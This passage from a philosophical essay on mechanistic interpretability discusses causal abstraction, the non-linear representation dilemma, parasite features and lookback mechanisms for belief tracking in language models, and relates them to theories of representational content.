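for every intervention i that has a counterpart. It must make no difference whether we intervene on the network and then simplify, or simplify and then intervene on the circuit. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone doesn't say where the network represents each variable. The grouping does that. For the larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, which distinguishes three shapes, a program confirmed the equation for all 81 inputs and for every swap, including 531,441 in which both intermediate values came from other inputs.

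The equation covers only states that some input can produce. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, but a researcher could set them to 1. The map would then give B₁ the value 1, for "same", because h₁ and h₂ are equal. But the network would behave as if the first two objects were 2 apart. If the last two objects matched, the network would output "no" where the circuit outputs "yes".

### Rotating a trained network

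When Geiger and other coauthors trained a network on the task instead of choosing its weights by hand, they found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. Geiger and colleagues consider this typical, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons.

*Causal Abstraction* has a small example of the problem. Two neurons, n₁ and n₂, encode two binary values, x₁ and x₂, at an angle of 20 degrees:

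n₁ = 0.94 x₁ + 0.34 x₂
n₂ = −0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

A later part of the model undoes the rotation and outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Suppose we want to take x₁ from the run (1, 0) and insert it into the run (0, 1). This should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. The neurons are at (0.94, −0.34) in the first run and (0.34, 0.94) in the second. Copying only n₁ puts them at (0.94, 0.94), which the later part decodes as x₁ = 0.56 and x₂ = 1.20, so the output is 0. The insertion works if we undo the rotation, replace x₁, and rotate back. The neurons are then at (1.28, 0.60), and the output is 1.

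Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it. The method makes swaps in rotated coordinates, compares the network's answers with those the circuit predicts, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until they agree as often as possible. Researchers then test the rotation on new pairs of inputs and measure the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In the network trained on the same-or-different task, rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal the three-gate circuit.

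A translation is any one-to-one redescription of a system's states in new variables, so the new values always determine the old ones. A rotation is one kind of translation. After a rotation, the vehicles for B₁ and B₂ are still easy to picture as directions in activation space or as regions on either side of a boundary.

### No computation without abstraction

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computational model only if that model is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They call this the "No Computation without Abstraction" principle, after Fodor's slogan about representation. They first present this condition as only necessary, but later are inclined to accept it as sufficient too.

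Piccinini wants to separate systems that compute from those that don't, whereas Geiger and colleagues want to know which computation a system implements. They leave open what counts as a computational model, so they don't need to exclude mousetraps from the systems that compute. Their account also doesn't give systems teleological functions, so it has no notion of miscomputation. If a fault changes the network's last weights to +0.99, the network stops implementing the circuit, and nothing in the account implies that it should have continued.

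The two accounts also disagree about whether computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger and colleagues say it is, in Woodward's sense of finding what makes a difference to what, and note that Piccinini's 2015 book denies this. Piccinini requires an explanation to describe components and their activities, while Geiger and colleagues require only that the right interventions have the right effects. The accounts agree about the hand-made network, where the first layer computes two distances and the second layer reads them, but they disagree when the only interventions with the right effects are very strange.

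### A vehicle without a location

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the same task. Its first gate, D₁, compares the first two objects. Its second gate, D₂, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. The output C copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

A translation turns this circuit, which doesn't seem to compare two judgments, into the three-gate circuit. The translation sets B₁ equal to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. D₂ is 1 exactly when the two pairs stand in the same relation, so comparing D₂ with D₁, the judgment about the first pair, recovers the judgment about the second. The translation is one-to-one, and the equation for abstraction holds.

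The difficulty is in the interventions. Suppose all four objects are 1, so that D₁, D₂ and C are all 1. The three-gate circuit predicts that changing B₁ to 0 will change the answer to "no". But changing D₁ to 0 has no effect on the answer, since nothing takes D₁ as input. Translated into the three-gate circuit's variables, this intervention changes B₂ as well as B₁. To change B₁ alone, we have to set D₁ to 0 and replace the function that computes D₂ with one that ignores the first two objects and outputs 1 if the last two differ. D₂ then becomes 0 and the answer is "no", as predicted.

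Geiger and colleagues argue that we have to identify the vehicle for "the first two objects are the same" by the operation that puts the system into the corresponding state, rather than simply as a set of points in the circuit's state space. Here, that operation includes rewriting the function of a gate. They think such a vehicle can even meet criteria for representation that Harding has proposed.

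One can read the value of B₁ from the circuit without any strange operation, because it is the value of D₁, but its influence has no location. In an ordinary run, no part of the circuit responds to whether the first pair matches, except as part of what D₂ computes. Replacing the function of D₂ gives the circuit a different part, so the experiment shows how the modified circuit works but provides little evidence about what produced the original answer.

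A defender could reply that D₂ must compute its answer somehow. If it contains two smaller gates that test the pairs and a third that compares their results, the vehicles exist inside D₂. But D₂ might instead look up the answer in a table of sixteen entries, one for each possible input, and then no state of the circuit plays the role of B₂. Neither the description that Geiger and colleagues give nor the success of their translation shows which method D₂ uses. A mechanistic explanation would have to describe what happens inside D₂. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that this circuit does not really implement the three-gate one, but they think the interventionist view of explanation can't justify that intuition by itself.

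### From Searle's wall to any network

The second circuit is a mild case of an old problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A physical system never returns to exactly the same state, so one can group its successive states under whatever labels the automaton requires. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him would match the steps of a word processor. The mapping from a warming rock to the sequence 0101 works the same way.

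David Chalmers replied that these mappings leave out structure. On his account, a computational state has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The causal relations among the parts must mirror those among the components, even in states the system never enters. Many philosophers hoped that such causal and counterfactual conditions would solve the problem, and the principle of Geiger and colleagues is a precise version of them.

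Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that conditions of this kind are not enough. If researchers may use any translation they like, they can map any algorithm for a task onto any network that meets five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Each layer has a different state for every input.
- Each layer has at least one state that leads to each possible answer.
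- The network has room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because a sufficiently complicated translation can calculate the algorithm's intermediate variables itself, so the network doesn't have to. If a layer's state is different for every input, the state identifies the input. The translation can then look up the input, calculate what the intermediate variables would be for it, and store each value in its own coordinates. After a researcher swaps one of these values, the translation only has to turn the new combination into some state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

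Most of the assumptions are weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. On a real chip, each layer has only finitely many states, so it can't give every possible text its own state, but it may still give each text in an experiment its own. The hand-made network breaks the second assumption because its first layer has the same state for the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1.

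### Maps that solve the task themselves

The theorem establishes only that a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one could be learned. They first returned to the same-or-different task, using a three-layer network and objects that were lists of four numbers. They compared three kinds of map: one that selects individual neurons, a rotation, and a non-linear map that is itself a reversible neural network. Selecting individual neurons generally gave the worst results. With rotations, accuracy in finding the two judgments was substantially lower in the third layer than in the first two. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the judgments had depended on the choice of map. The most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

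An algorithm that copies only the first object and then computes the answer in a single step was harder to find, and accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the network does encode the first object and that the non-linear map was too small to extract it.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same order or the reverse order. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, including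 before that point. The accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

These random models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The better explanation is that the non-linear map has learned to solve it. The map takes in a state that still contains the whole sentence, works out the order of the names, and returns a state that leads to the right name. The swap then succeeds because the map, rather than the model, computes the answer.

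Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way if they allow only rotations, but they will find whatever they look for if they allow every map. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and point out that researchers never settled a similar debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations.

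### Which maps to allow

One reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer of a network begins by taking dot products, so it can directly read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. A vector's direction stored which symbol came next, and its order of magnitude stored that symbol's position. The researchers compared these layers of magnitude to an onion, and no rotation separates them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, accordingly advise treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test.

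Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalization. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgments, an explanation that identifies her method predicts that she will also solve it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating such variables in language models helped to predict how the models would do on variants of a task, such as one where a price appears in Turkish lira.

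The maps of Sutter and colleagues fail one test of this kind. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that the maps had learned something about particular names and not a variable that the model uses for any name. Yet the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, which the theorem doesn't explain. Generalization is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have to decide how far from the training examples a map must still work. This standard is easier to apply to a task with a clear range of variants than to language in general.

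A third reply, close to Shagrir's semantic account, is to decide on independent grounds which states represent what, and accept only mappings that respect those assignments. This would exclude a mapping whose "same" state does not represent sameness. But this reply doesn't help if the states get their content from the mapping. Geiger and colleagues suggest, as a natural option, that a vehicle inherits its content from the corresponding variable in the algorithm. On that view, a network that implements every algorithm for a task would also represent everything those algorithms represent.

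Another possible response is to accept the theorem as good news, because each mapping gives a researcher a way to control the network in terms she understands. For example, she can change a variable labeled "first pair" and get the predicted answer. The experiments with random models make this hard to accept as an explanation of the network, since the mapping does most of the computation that makes this control possible.

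Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask a more modest question, whether two networks use the same method, without having to identify the method. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and made 100 transformers for each. Four procedures sort the list and two count duplicates. Their score is high when the networks' internal representations can't be told apart. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, it averaged 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models and at least 0.73 within each family, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

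But their method doesn't avoid the dilemma. They define two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both. If translations were unrestricted, every network that solves the task and meets the other assumptions would implement every algorithm for it, so all interpretations would be equivalent. The scores can separate sorting from counting because they measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's representations into another's, and requiring linearity again limits the maps.

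### Parasite features

Allowing only linear maps is less safe than it looked. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an ordinary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No later component uses its output, so the model's behavior doesn't change.

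A rotation can nevertheless make gender seem to control the verb. Suppose that the model also has a direction for number, with singular subjects at −0.5 and plural ones at +0.5, and that it writes "are" whenever this value is positive. The man is then at (−1, −0.5) and the woman at (1, −0.5). Now rotate by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate that lies halfway between gender and number. Moving it from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both values:

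(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The value for number is now positive, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The two sentences differed in gender, but the rotation connected that difference to number, which changed the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

This simple parasite would fail a thorough test. Swapping the coordinate between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the model would still write "is" where the invented rule requires "are". But pretrained models have many directions that separate inputs and many others that change outputs, and distributed alignment search can combine the two kinds. Sutter and colleagues report using it to find parasite features in two real tasks, subject-verb agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

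They conclude that behaving like the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. On the mechanistic account, the feature must also help produce the output in ordinary runs. Although the swap affects the verb, gender plays no part in producing it in ordinary runs. The components that choose the verb then receive the same input about number whether the subject is a man or a woman, and they never read the gender neuron.

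### Counting the bits

Physical-computational equivalence requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of a computation as the state it maps to. This requirement seems at first to exclude the maps in the 2025 theorem, because the theorem needs layers whose state differs for every input. If four objects are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, such a layer carries 4 bits about the input, while the two judgments B₁ and B₂ carry only 2. The heated rock failed because of the same kind of surplus information.

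But the requirement, when applied this strictly, also excludes the hand-made network. When the first two objects differ, the network's first layer records which of them is 1. This layer has three possible states for each pair, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so it carries 1.5 bits per pair, or 3 bits in all. Transformers would fall much further short of the requirement, since their layers usually keep far more information about a text than any one task requires.

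Piccinini could reply that the vehicle is only an aspect of the layer. The sum h₁ + h₂ is either 0 or 1, and it carries exactly the 1 bit that B₁ does. But allowing aspects also lets the unwanted maps back in. A non-linear translation picks out an aspect of the layer too, namely whatever the states it maps to "same" have in common. That aspect also carries 1 bit, so counting bits can't distinguish it from the sum.

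The gate that follows an AND gate in a circuit treats all the AND gate's low voltages alike. Similarly, the second layer of the hand-made network reads h₁ and h₂ only through their sum. We could therefore also require that later components respond alike to states that a map groups together and differently to states that it separates, both in ordinary runs and after a swap. The circuit in which nothing reads D₁ fails this condition, and so does the gender neuron. A random network would almost certainly fail it too, since its next layer generally responds differently to every state, whatever label the map gives it. In a trained network the condition will hold only approximately. Researchers would have to test it on the components that come next, because the final answer can be right even when no component treats the states as the map does.

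## Tracking a character's beliefs and the content of signals

States that later components treat alike need not be about anything. Stories whose characters know different things are useful for studying this, because a model answering questions about them has to both find the right part of the story and repeat what it finds there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports separate states for these two jobs, one that works like an address and one that carries the answer.

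### Two copies of an identifier

In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, a model should answer "beer". Asked what he believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", because the task's rules limit characters' beliefs to what they did or saw. Prakash and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open model that Meta released in 2024, which got 95 per cent of such questions right. On their account, it works in five steps:

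1. The model gives each character, container and drink an identifier that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
2. Attention heads copy the identifiers of Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer", next to the beer's own identifier, "first drink". They do the same for Carla, the cup and "coffee".
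3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, heads copy the identifiers of both to the last position of the prompt.
4. Heads at the last position use these copies as a query. The copies stored at "beer" match it, so the heads attend there and fetch the identifier "first drink".
5. In later layers, "first drink" becomes a query in turn. It matches the identifier at "beer", and this time the heads fetch the word.

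Prakash and colleagues call each fetch a lookback. The copy of the identifier stored in the story is the address, the copy at the end is the pointer, and what the heads fetch is the payload. An induction head compares a stored mark with the current token itself, whereas a lookback compares two copies of one identifier. Lookbacks suit a system that processes the story before the question, because it only has to label things so that it can find them later, rather than work out every possible answer in advance.

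### Changing one copy or both

The best evidence for a pointer comes from a patching experiment. Suppose the first drink in a story is beer, and the question is about Carla and her cup, so the answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers take the vector at the last position of the second run and insert it into the first run. If the vector contains the word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the identifier "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the first story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. With patches between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". With patches after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The last position therefore holds a pointer until about layer 52, and the word arrives in the next few layers.

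Other patches located the earlier steps.

| What the researchers replaced | Layers where it worked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers at the characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | The story's other drink |
| Addresses and identifiers stored at the drinks | 33–38 | The story's other drink |
| Pointer at the last position | 34–52 | The story's other drink |
| Word at the last position | After 56 | The drink from the second story |

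The first of these experiments had to hold the drinks' vectors fixed. Otherwise the replacement changed the addresses along with the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer did not reliably switch. We would expect this if both copies come from the same source.

The model seems to use another lookback when the story states whether one character can see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Patching this information into the sentence about who sees whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching it into the question worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but both together did, presumably because the pointer and the address have to match. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback fetches the identifier of the character whom Bob sees, but they can't determine this from stories with two characters.

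The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, always on stories that the model had answered correctly. On a more varied set of stories, the pointers in Llama-3-70B appeared in similar layers but in very different subspaces. So the model doesn't use a single direction for "first drink" in every text, though the identifier plays the same role in both sets of stories.

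### Position, name and target

Order is enough to tell two or three things apart, but it works less well for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they also use other kinds of pointer. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and must say what Tim loves. The experiment replaces the vector at the last position with one from another prompt, where the question is about Ann, who comes second there and loves pie. The model should answer "jam" if the vector points to the second pair, "ale" if it points to whatever goes with Ann, and "pie" if it points directly to "pie".

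All three kinds of pointer affected the answers. When a small Gemma model read a list of 20 groups of words, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combines the three pointers. Its predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

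The supposed pointer to "pie" might have been the word "pie" itself, already retrieved. To check this, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. Patching the vector from the second prompt into the first just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching it one layer later did. The earlier vector was therefore a pointer, and the first prompt contained no "cod" for the model to retrieve with it.

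These results limit the order-based account more than the general idea of a lookback, since all three pointers still have to find something in the text. But models can keep only a limited number of pairs apart. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured the list length at which models' recall of pairs fell halfway to chance. That length was three pairs for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and four for one with 12 billion. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's limit of 24 pairs. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how many pairs a model can keep apart, and the paper associates the difference with the models' training.

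### Correlation, use and error

A state can carry information about something without any component using that information. Even when a component does use it, the state may not be something that can be wrong.

Shannon's measure concerns only correlation. If the two characters are equally likely to come first, Bob's identifier carries 1 bit about which one did. Prakash and colleagues drew the contents of the containers from a list of 23, so if all 23 are equally likely, the fetched word carries log₂ 23, or about 4.5, bits about what is in the bottle. Like the position signal in GPT-2 small, the identifier "first drink" carries no such information by itself.

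Information in this sense is easy to find in a transformer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proved that, under a mild assumption, a language model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. A probe that reads a property from these vectors therefore reveals little about what the model does with that information.

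Fred Dretske used a stricter notion, on which a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire only where nothing else could have produced the smoke. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, this rules out misrepresentation if representing something just means carrying information about it. A looser notion of correlation doesn't solve the problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, show this with an example based on Jerry Fodor's work. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. We want to call the second case a mistake, but the state correlates perfectly with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is what it represents, it is never wrong.

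Dretske and Ruth Millikan answered that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which may differ from what it actually correlates with. The state in the example could have the function of indicating dogs because that is how it helped the animal or its ancestors. Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria for neural networks that also require more than correlation. Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, summarize them as follows:

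- Information: the state carries information about a property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state could misrepresent the property.

They illustrate the third criterion with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. If both faces in the second pair are smiling but a researcher sets the variable for that pair to "different", both the variable and the answer are wrong.

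On Nicholas Shea's account, a system has a task function if it produces some outcome robustly, under varied conditions, and evolution, learning or something similar has stabilized this behaviour. A state represents a condition if the relation between them explains how the system achieves the outcome. That relation may be a correlation, or a correspondence like the one between a map and a city. Whether the system's representations are correct then helps to explain why it succeeds or fails. Since learning can stabilize behaviour, a trained model can have representations without having evolved.

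Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation criterion because a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman instead asks whether the information enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and whether the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The examples count against a simple link between accuracy and success, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and both maps meet it.

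### What the identifier is about

The identifier at "Bob" carries information about order. Later components depend on the identifier, but perhaps not on what it indicates about order. A cloakroom attendant might hand out numbered tickets as people arrive, so that ticket 1 shows who came first. To return a coat, the attendant only has to match the number on the ticket to the number on the hanger. If someone swapped the numbers 1 and 2 on both the tickets and the hangers, everyone would still get the right coat. Prakash and colleagues did something similar when they let the addresses change along with the pointer. The identifiers were then wrong about the order but still matched, and the model no longer switched reliably to the other drink.

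On Shea's account, then, the identifier does not represent order in this task, because its relation to order doesn't explain the correct answers. The model answers correctly because Bob has the same identifier in the story and in the question. If the identifier is about anything, it is about Bob, and it works like a name. Another of the team's experiments supports this reading. In some stories, the question was about one character's belief and the other character's container, so the right answer was "unknown". When the researchers gave the character in the question the other character's identifier, the answer changed to the drink in the container. The model had in effect mistaken one character for the other, which is an error about identity rather than order.

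Harding's criteria leave more room for disagreement. The identifier carries information about order, changing it can change the answer, and a researcher can set it to "second" when Bob came first. If these facts are enough to show use and misrepresentation, the identifier represents order, but so does the cloakroom ticket when the attendant only matches numbers. A stricter reading of "use" avoids this result, since the criterion requires the system to use the information and not just the state that carries it.

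The answer could change with the task. If the question were who acted first, a model might use the same identifier because it indicates order. Harding's criteria allow for this because they apply to one task at a time. Yetman considers this restriction a weakness in a general account, since a map of Toronto helps to explain many journeys. For identifiers it seems more like a strength, because the same state can be a mere label in one task and a record of order in another.

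The pointers in longer lists also show how information and reference can differ. In an ordinary run, "the second pair", "whatever goes with Ann" and "the word 'pie'" all lead to the same place, but they carry different information, just as "the second speaker" and "Ann" can pick out one person in different ways. Patching separates these descriptions by inserting a pointer into a text where they lead to different places. This partly answers Fodor, because it shows which of several correlated properties later components respond to. It doesn't show that the pointer is a claim about any of those properties. A name by itself is neither true nor false, and the same seems to hold for a pointer until the model attaches it to the wrong person or thing.

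### What the fetched word is about

The fetched word meets Harding's criteria more easily. It carries information about what Bob put in the bottle, and replacing it changed the answer in all 80 cases. It can also be wrong, as it was whenever the researchers inserted "tea" into a story without any tea. Shea's account gives the same result. Training favoured correct answers, and the model gives them because the word it fetches corresponds to the drink in the story. It doesn't matter that Bob doesn't exist, since the word can still be wrong about the story.

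It is harder to tell what the fetched word "beer" represents. In the basic stories, the drink Bob poured into the bottle, the drink he believes is in it and the drink actually in it are always the same. The word correlates equally well with all three, so these stories don't show whether it represents a belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences that separate belief from reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked only for linear subspaces, since unrestricted maps can find almost any algorithm in a network. In three 7-billion-parameter models, a subspace trained to control the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about the real colour, with 89 to 95 per cent of the effect. A different subspace at the end of the question determined which of the two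 colours the model gave. Replacing its values with those from another run could change "blue" to "red" without bringing in a colour from that run.

The state for "blue" therefore doesn't indicate whether blue is the believed colour or the real one, which depends on the route by which the model reads the state. "Blue" is right as an answer about Anna's belief and wrong as an answer about the cup's real colour, so it can be right or wrong only in combination with the object and the point of view that the question selects. Harding's third criterion is therefore easier to apply to this combination than to the colour alone.

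The part that selects a point of view isn't specific to beliefs either. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compared beliefs with counterfactuals, fiction and the past. A subspace trained to control one of these also controlled the others, recovering 71 to 89 per cent of the effect, depending on the model.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) extended the comparison to photographs and computer code. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and the owner then drives the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice still believes it is on Elm Avenue, and a photograph taken before the move also shows it there. The counterpart in Python is a copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the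 same heads in the middle layers responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. Heads in later layers then retrieved the old or the current value.

To test whether the three cases share a signal, Sahin and colleagues changed the output of 22 of the middle heads. A change calculated from photographs shifted the answers about Alice's belief by 23.2 points, one calculated from beliefs by 20.9, and one calculated from code by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On questions about photographs, for example, the change calculated from code had 23 per cent of the effect of the one calculated from photographs. In a separate experiment, changing the residual stream before the retrieval heads moved their attention from the old location to the new one, or the other way round. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal is an abstract pointer to "the old value" or "the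 current value", but caution that with only two locations to choose from, a pointer is hard to tell apart from a bias towards one of them.

Researchers caused all the errors in these experiments. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) describes errors that models make on their own when they answer questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks. With four levels of belief, 75 per cent of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B were correct answers to a question with fewer levels. In most of these errors, the model relied mainly on the paragraph relevant to the simpler question. It had retrieved something true about the story that did not answer the question asked. Under a theory that assigned content only to the retrieved item, that content would be true even though the model's answer was wrong.

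### Whether transmission is enough for content

If transmitting information were enough for content, almost every state in a transformer would be about almost everything in the text. The vector at "beer" may carry information about the length of the sentence or the first letter of Bob's name, whether or not any component uses it. If Illari is also right that every productive cause transmits information, every link in every mechanism, including the pins of a lock, would represent something. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine learning is already close to this position, because researchers call nearly anything between a network's input and its output a representation.

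Requiring a later component to use the state excludes many of these cases, but not all. Bob's identifier carries information about order, it reaches two places, and the model can't answer without it. But it doesn't represent order in this task, because only whether the copies match matters. So a state may carry information about something, and later components may use that state, without the state representing that thing.

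Transmission also fails to explain error. If noise changes "beer" to "tea" on the way to the last position, the result carries less information about the story, but nothing in Shannon's theory makes it false. To call it false, we have to say what the state at that position should correspond to. Training can supply this standard, because it favoured weights that retrieve the drink in the story. A theory of content based on transmission therefore has to include functions as well. This is not an objection to Illari's theory, which is about causes rather than meaning.

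Arnon Levy is more sceptical about information in biology. He argued in 2011 that biologists are using a fiction when they describe genes as sending instructions or cells as reading them. The fiction is useful because imagining a sender, a message and a receiver helps people to see real causal facts about which molecules vary, which ones respond and how the response depends on the variation. His argument applies to talk of meaning, not to Shannon's measure of information, which describes real correlations.

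Levy's view fits the identifier well. "Address", "pointer" and "looking back" come from computer programming, and we can replace each with a description of vectors, queries and keys. The metaphor still led Prakash and colleagues to predict the odd answer "beer", which is the kind of usefulness he has in mind. They could have made the same prediction from the equations if they had known which vectors to compare.

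The fetched word is a harder case for Levy. To explain why the model's answer is a mistake, we have to say that the word is wrong about the story. Levy could reply that only the final answer can be mistaken, because people read it and know what it means, while the model's internal states merely cause it. The errors involving several levels of belief count against this reply. Their pattern is difficult to describe without mentioning whose belief the model retrieved, and the retrieval happens before anyone reads the answer. A fictionalist can still treat this description as a convenient summary of many causal facts. But then the fiction plays the same explanatory role as Shea's account of content, and there is little reason to prefer it.

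### Whether content determines the computation

For Piccinini, a computation can have content but doesn't need it. The lookback could manipulate the same vectors by the same rule even if its words were nonsense. Shagrir objects that the physical facts may not determine which computation a system performs. He imagines a gate whose inputs and output can each be a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count medium and high as 1 and low as 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR. If we instead count medium as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the same gate computes AND. On Shagrir's view, what the states represent determines which computation is relevant.

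Piccinini would look at what the gate is connected to. If the next component responds in the same way to medium and high voltages, the gate computes OR for that component. If it responds differently to all three voltages, neither OR nor AND describes the gate completely, and the gate computes a three-valued function. A defender of the semantic view might connect the gate to two components that group the voltages differently, but then it seems natural to say that the gate computes OR for one and AND for the other. This description still doesn't mention what any voltage represents.

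The heads that detect outdated beliefs, photographs and lists let us test the same disagreement in a real model. If subject matter determined which computation the heads perform, they would perform at least three, about minds, pictures and code. The experiments of Sahin and colleagues favour describing them as performing one computation with several uses, since a signal calculated from one case can change the answer in another. A semantic theorist could reply that the three cases share a more abstract content, namely that something no longer matches its source. The heads' outputs in the code task fit this description well. But we can identify the heads, their signal and the later heads that respond to it by intervening on them, without first deciding whether the signal has that content.

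They would be hard to find without appealing to meaning, however. Sahin and colleagues had to understand the stories and programs to choose pairs that differed only in whether something was out of date. They also had to know where Alice would look for the truck to judge whether an answer was right. As with Rescorla's adding machines, we can't explain why the computation succeeds without saying what the answers are about.

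Combining the semantic view with a historical theory of content has an odd consequence. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of Llama-3-70B. Shea accepts that a system formed by chance would have no settled content at first, because nothing would have stabilized its behaviour. Yet the new model would match the same identifiers, fetch the same words and give the same answers as the trained one. If content determined the computation, the two models would compute different things until the new one had learned from feedback. It is more plausible that they perform the same computation from the start, although only the trained model has a history that gives its states content.

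## Activations and training data passed between models

A vector taken from Llama-3-70B would have exactly the same effect in another model with the same weights. But most pairs of models have different weights, and often different numbers of layers and vectors of different lengths. If vehicles are medium-independent, one might still expect a state from one model to work in another. Researchers have tried to transfer states between such models, partly because this might let models communicate faster than by writing text to each other.

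### Injecting a translated state

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested activation transfer between four small open models. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B read text from left to right, while FLAN-T5-base has an encoder that attends in both directions. For each pair, a small neural network learned to map the source model's middle-layer vector for a question to the target model's vector for the same question.

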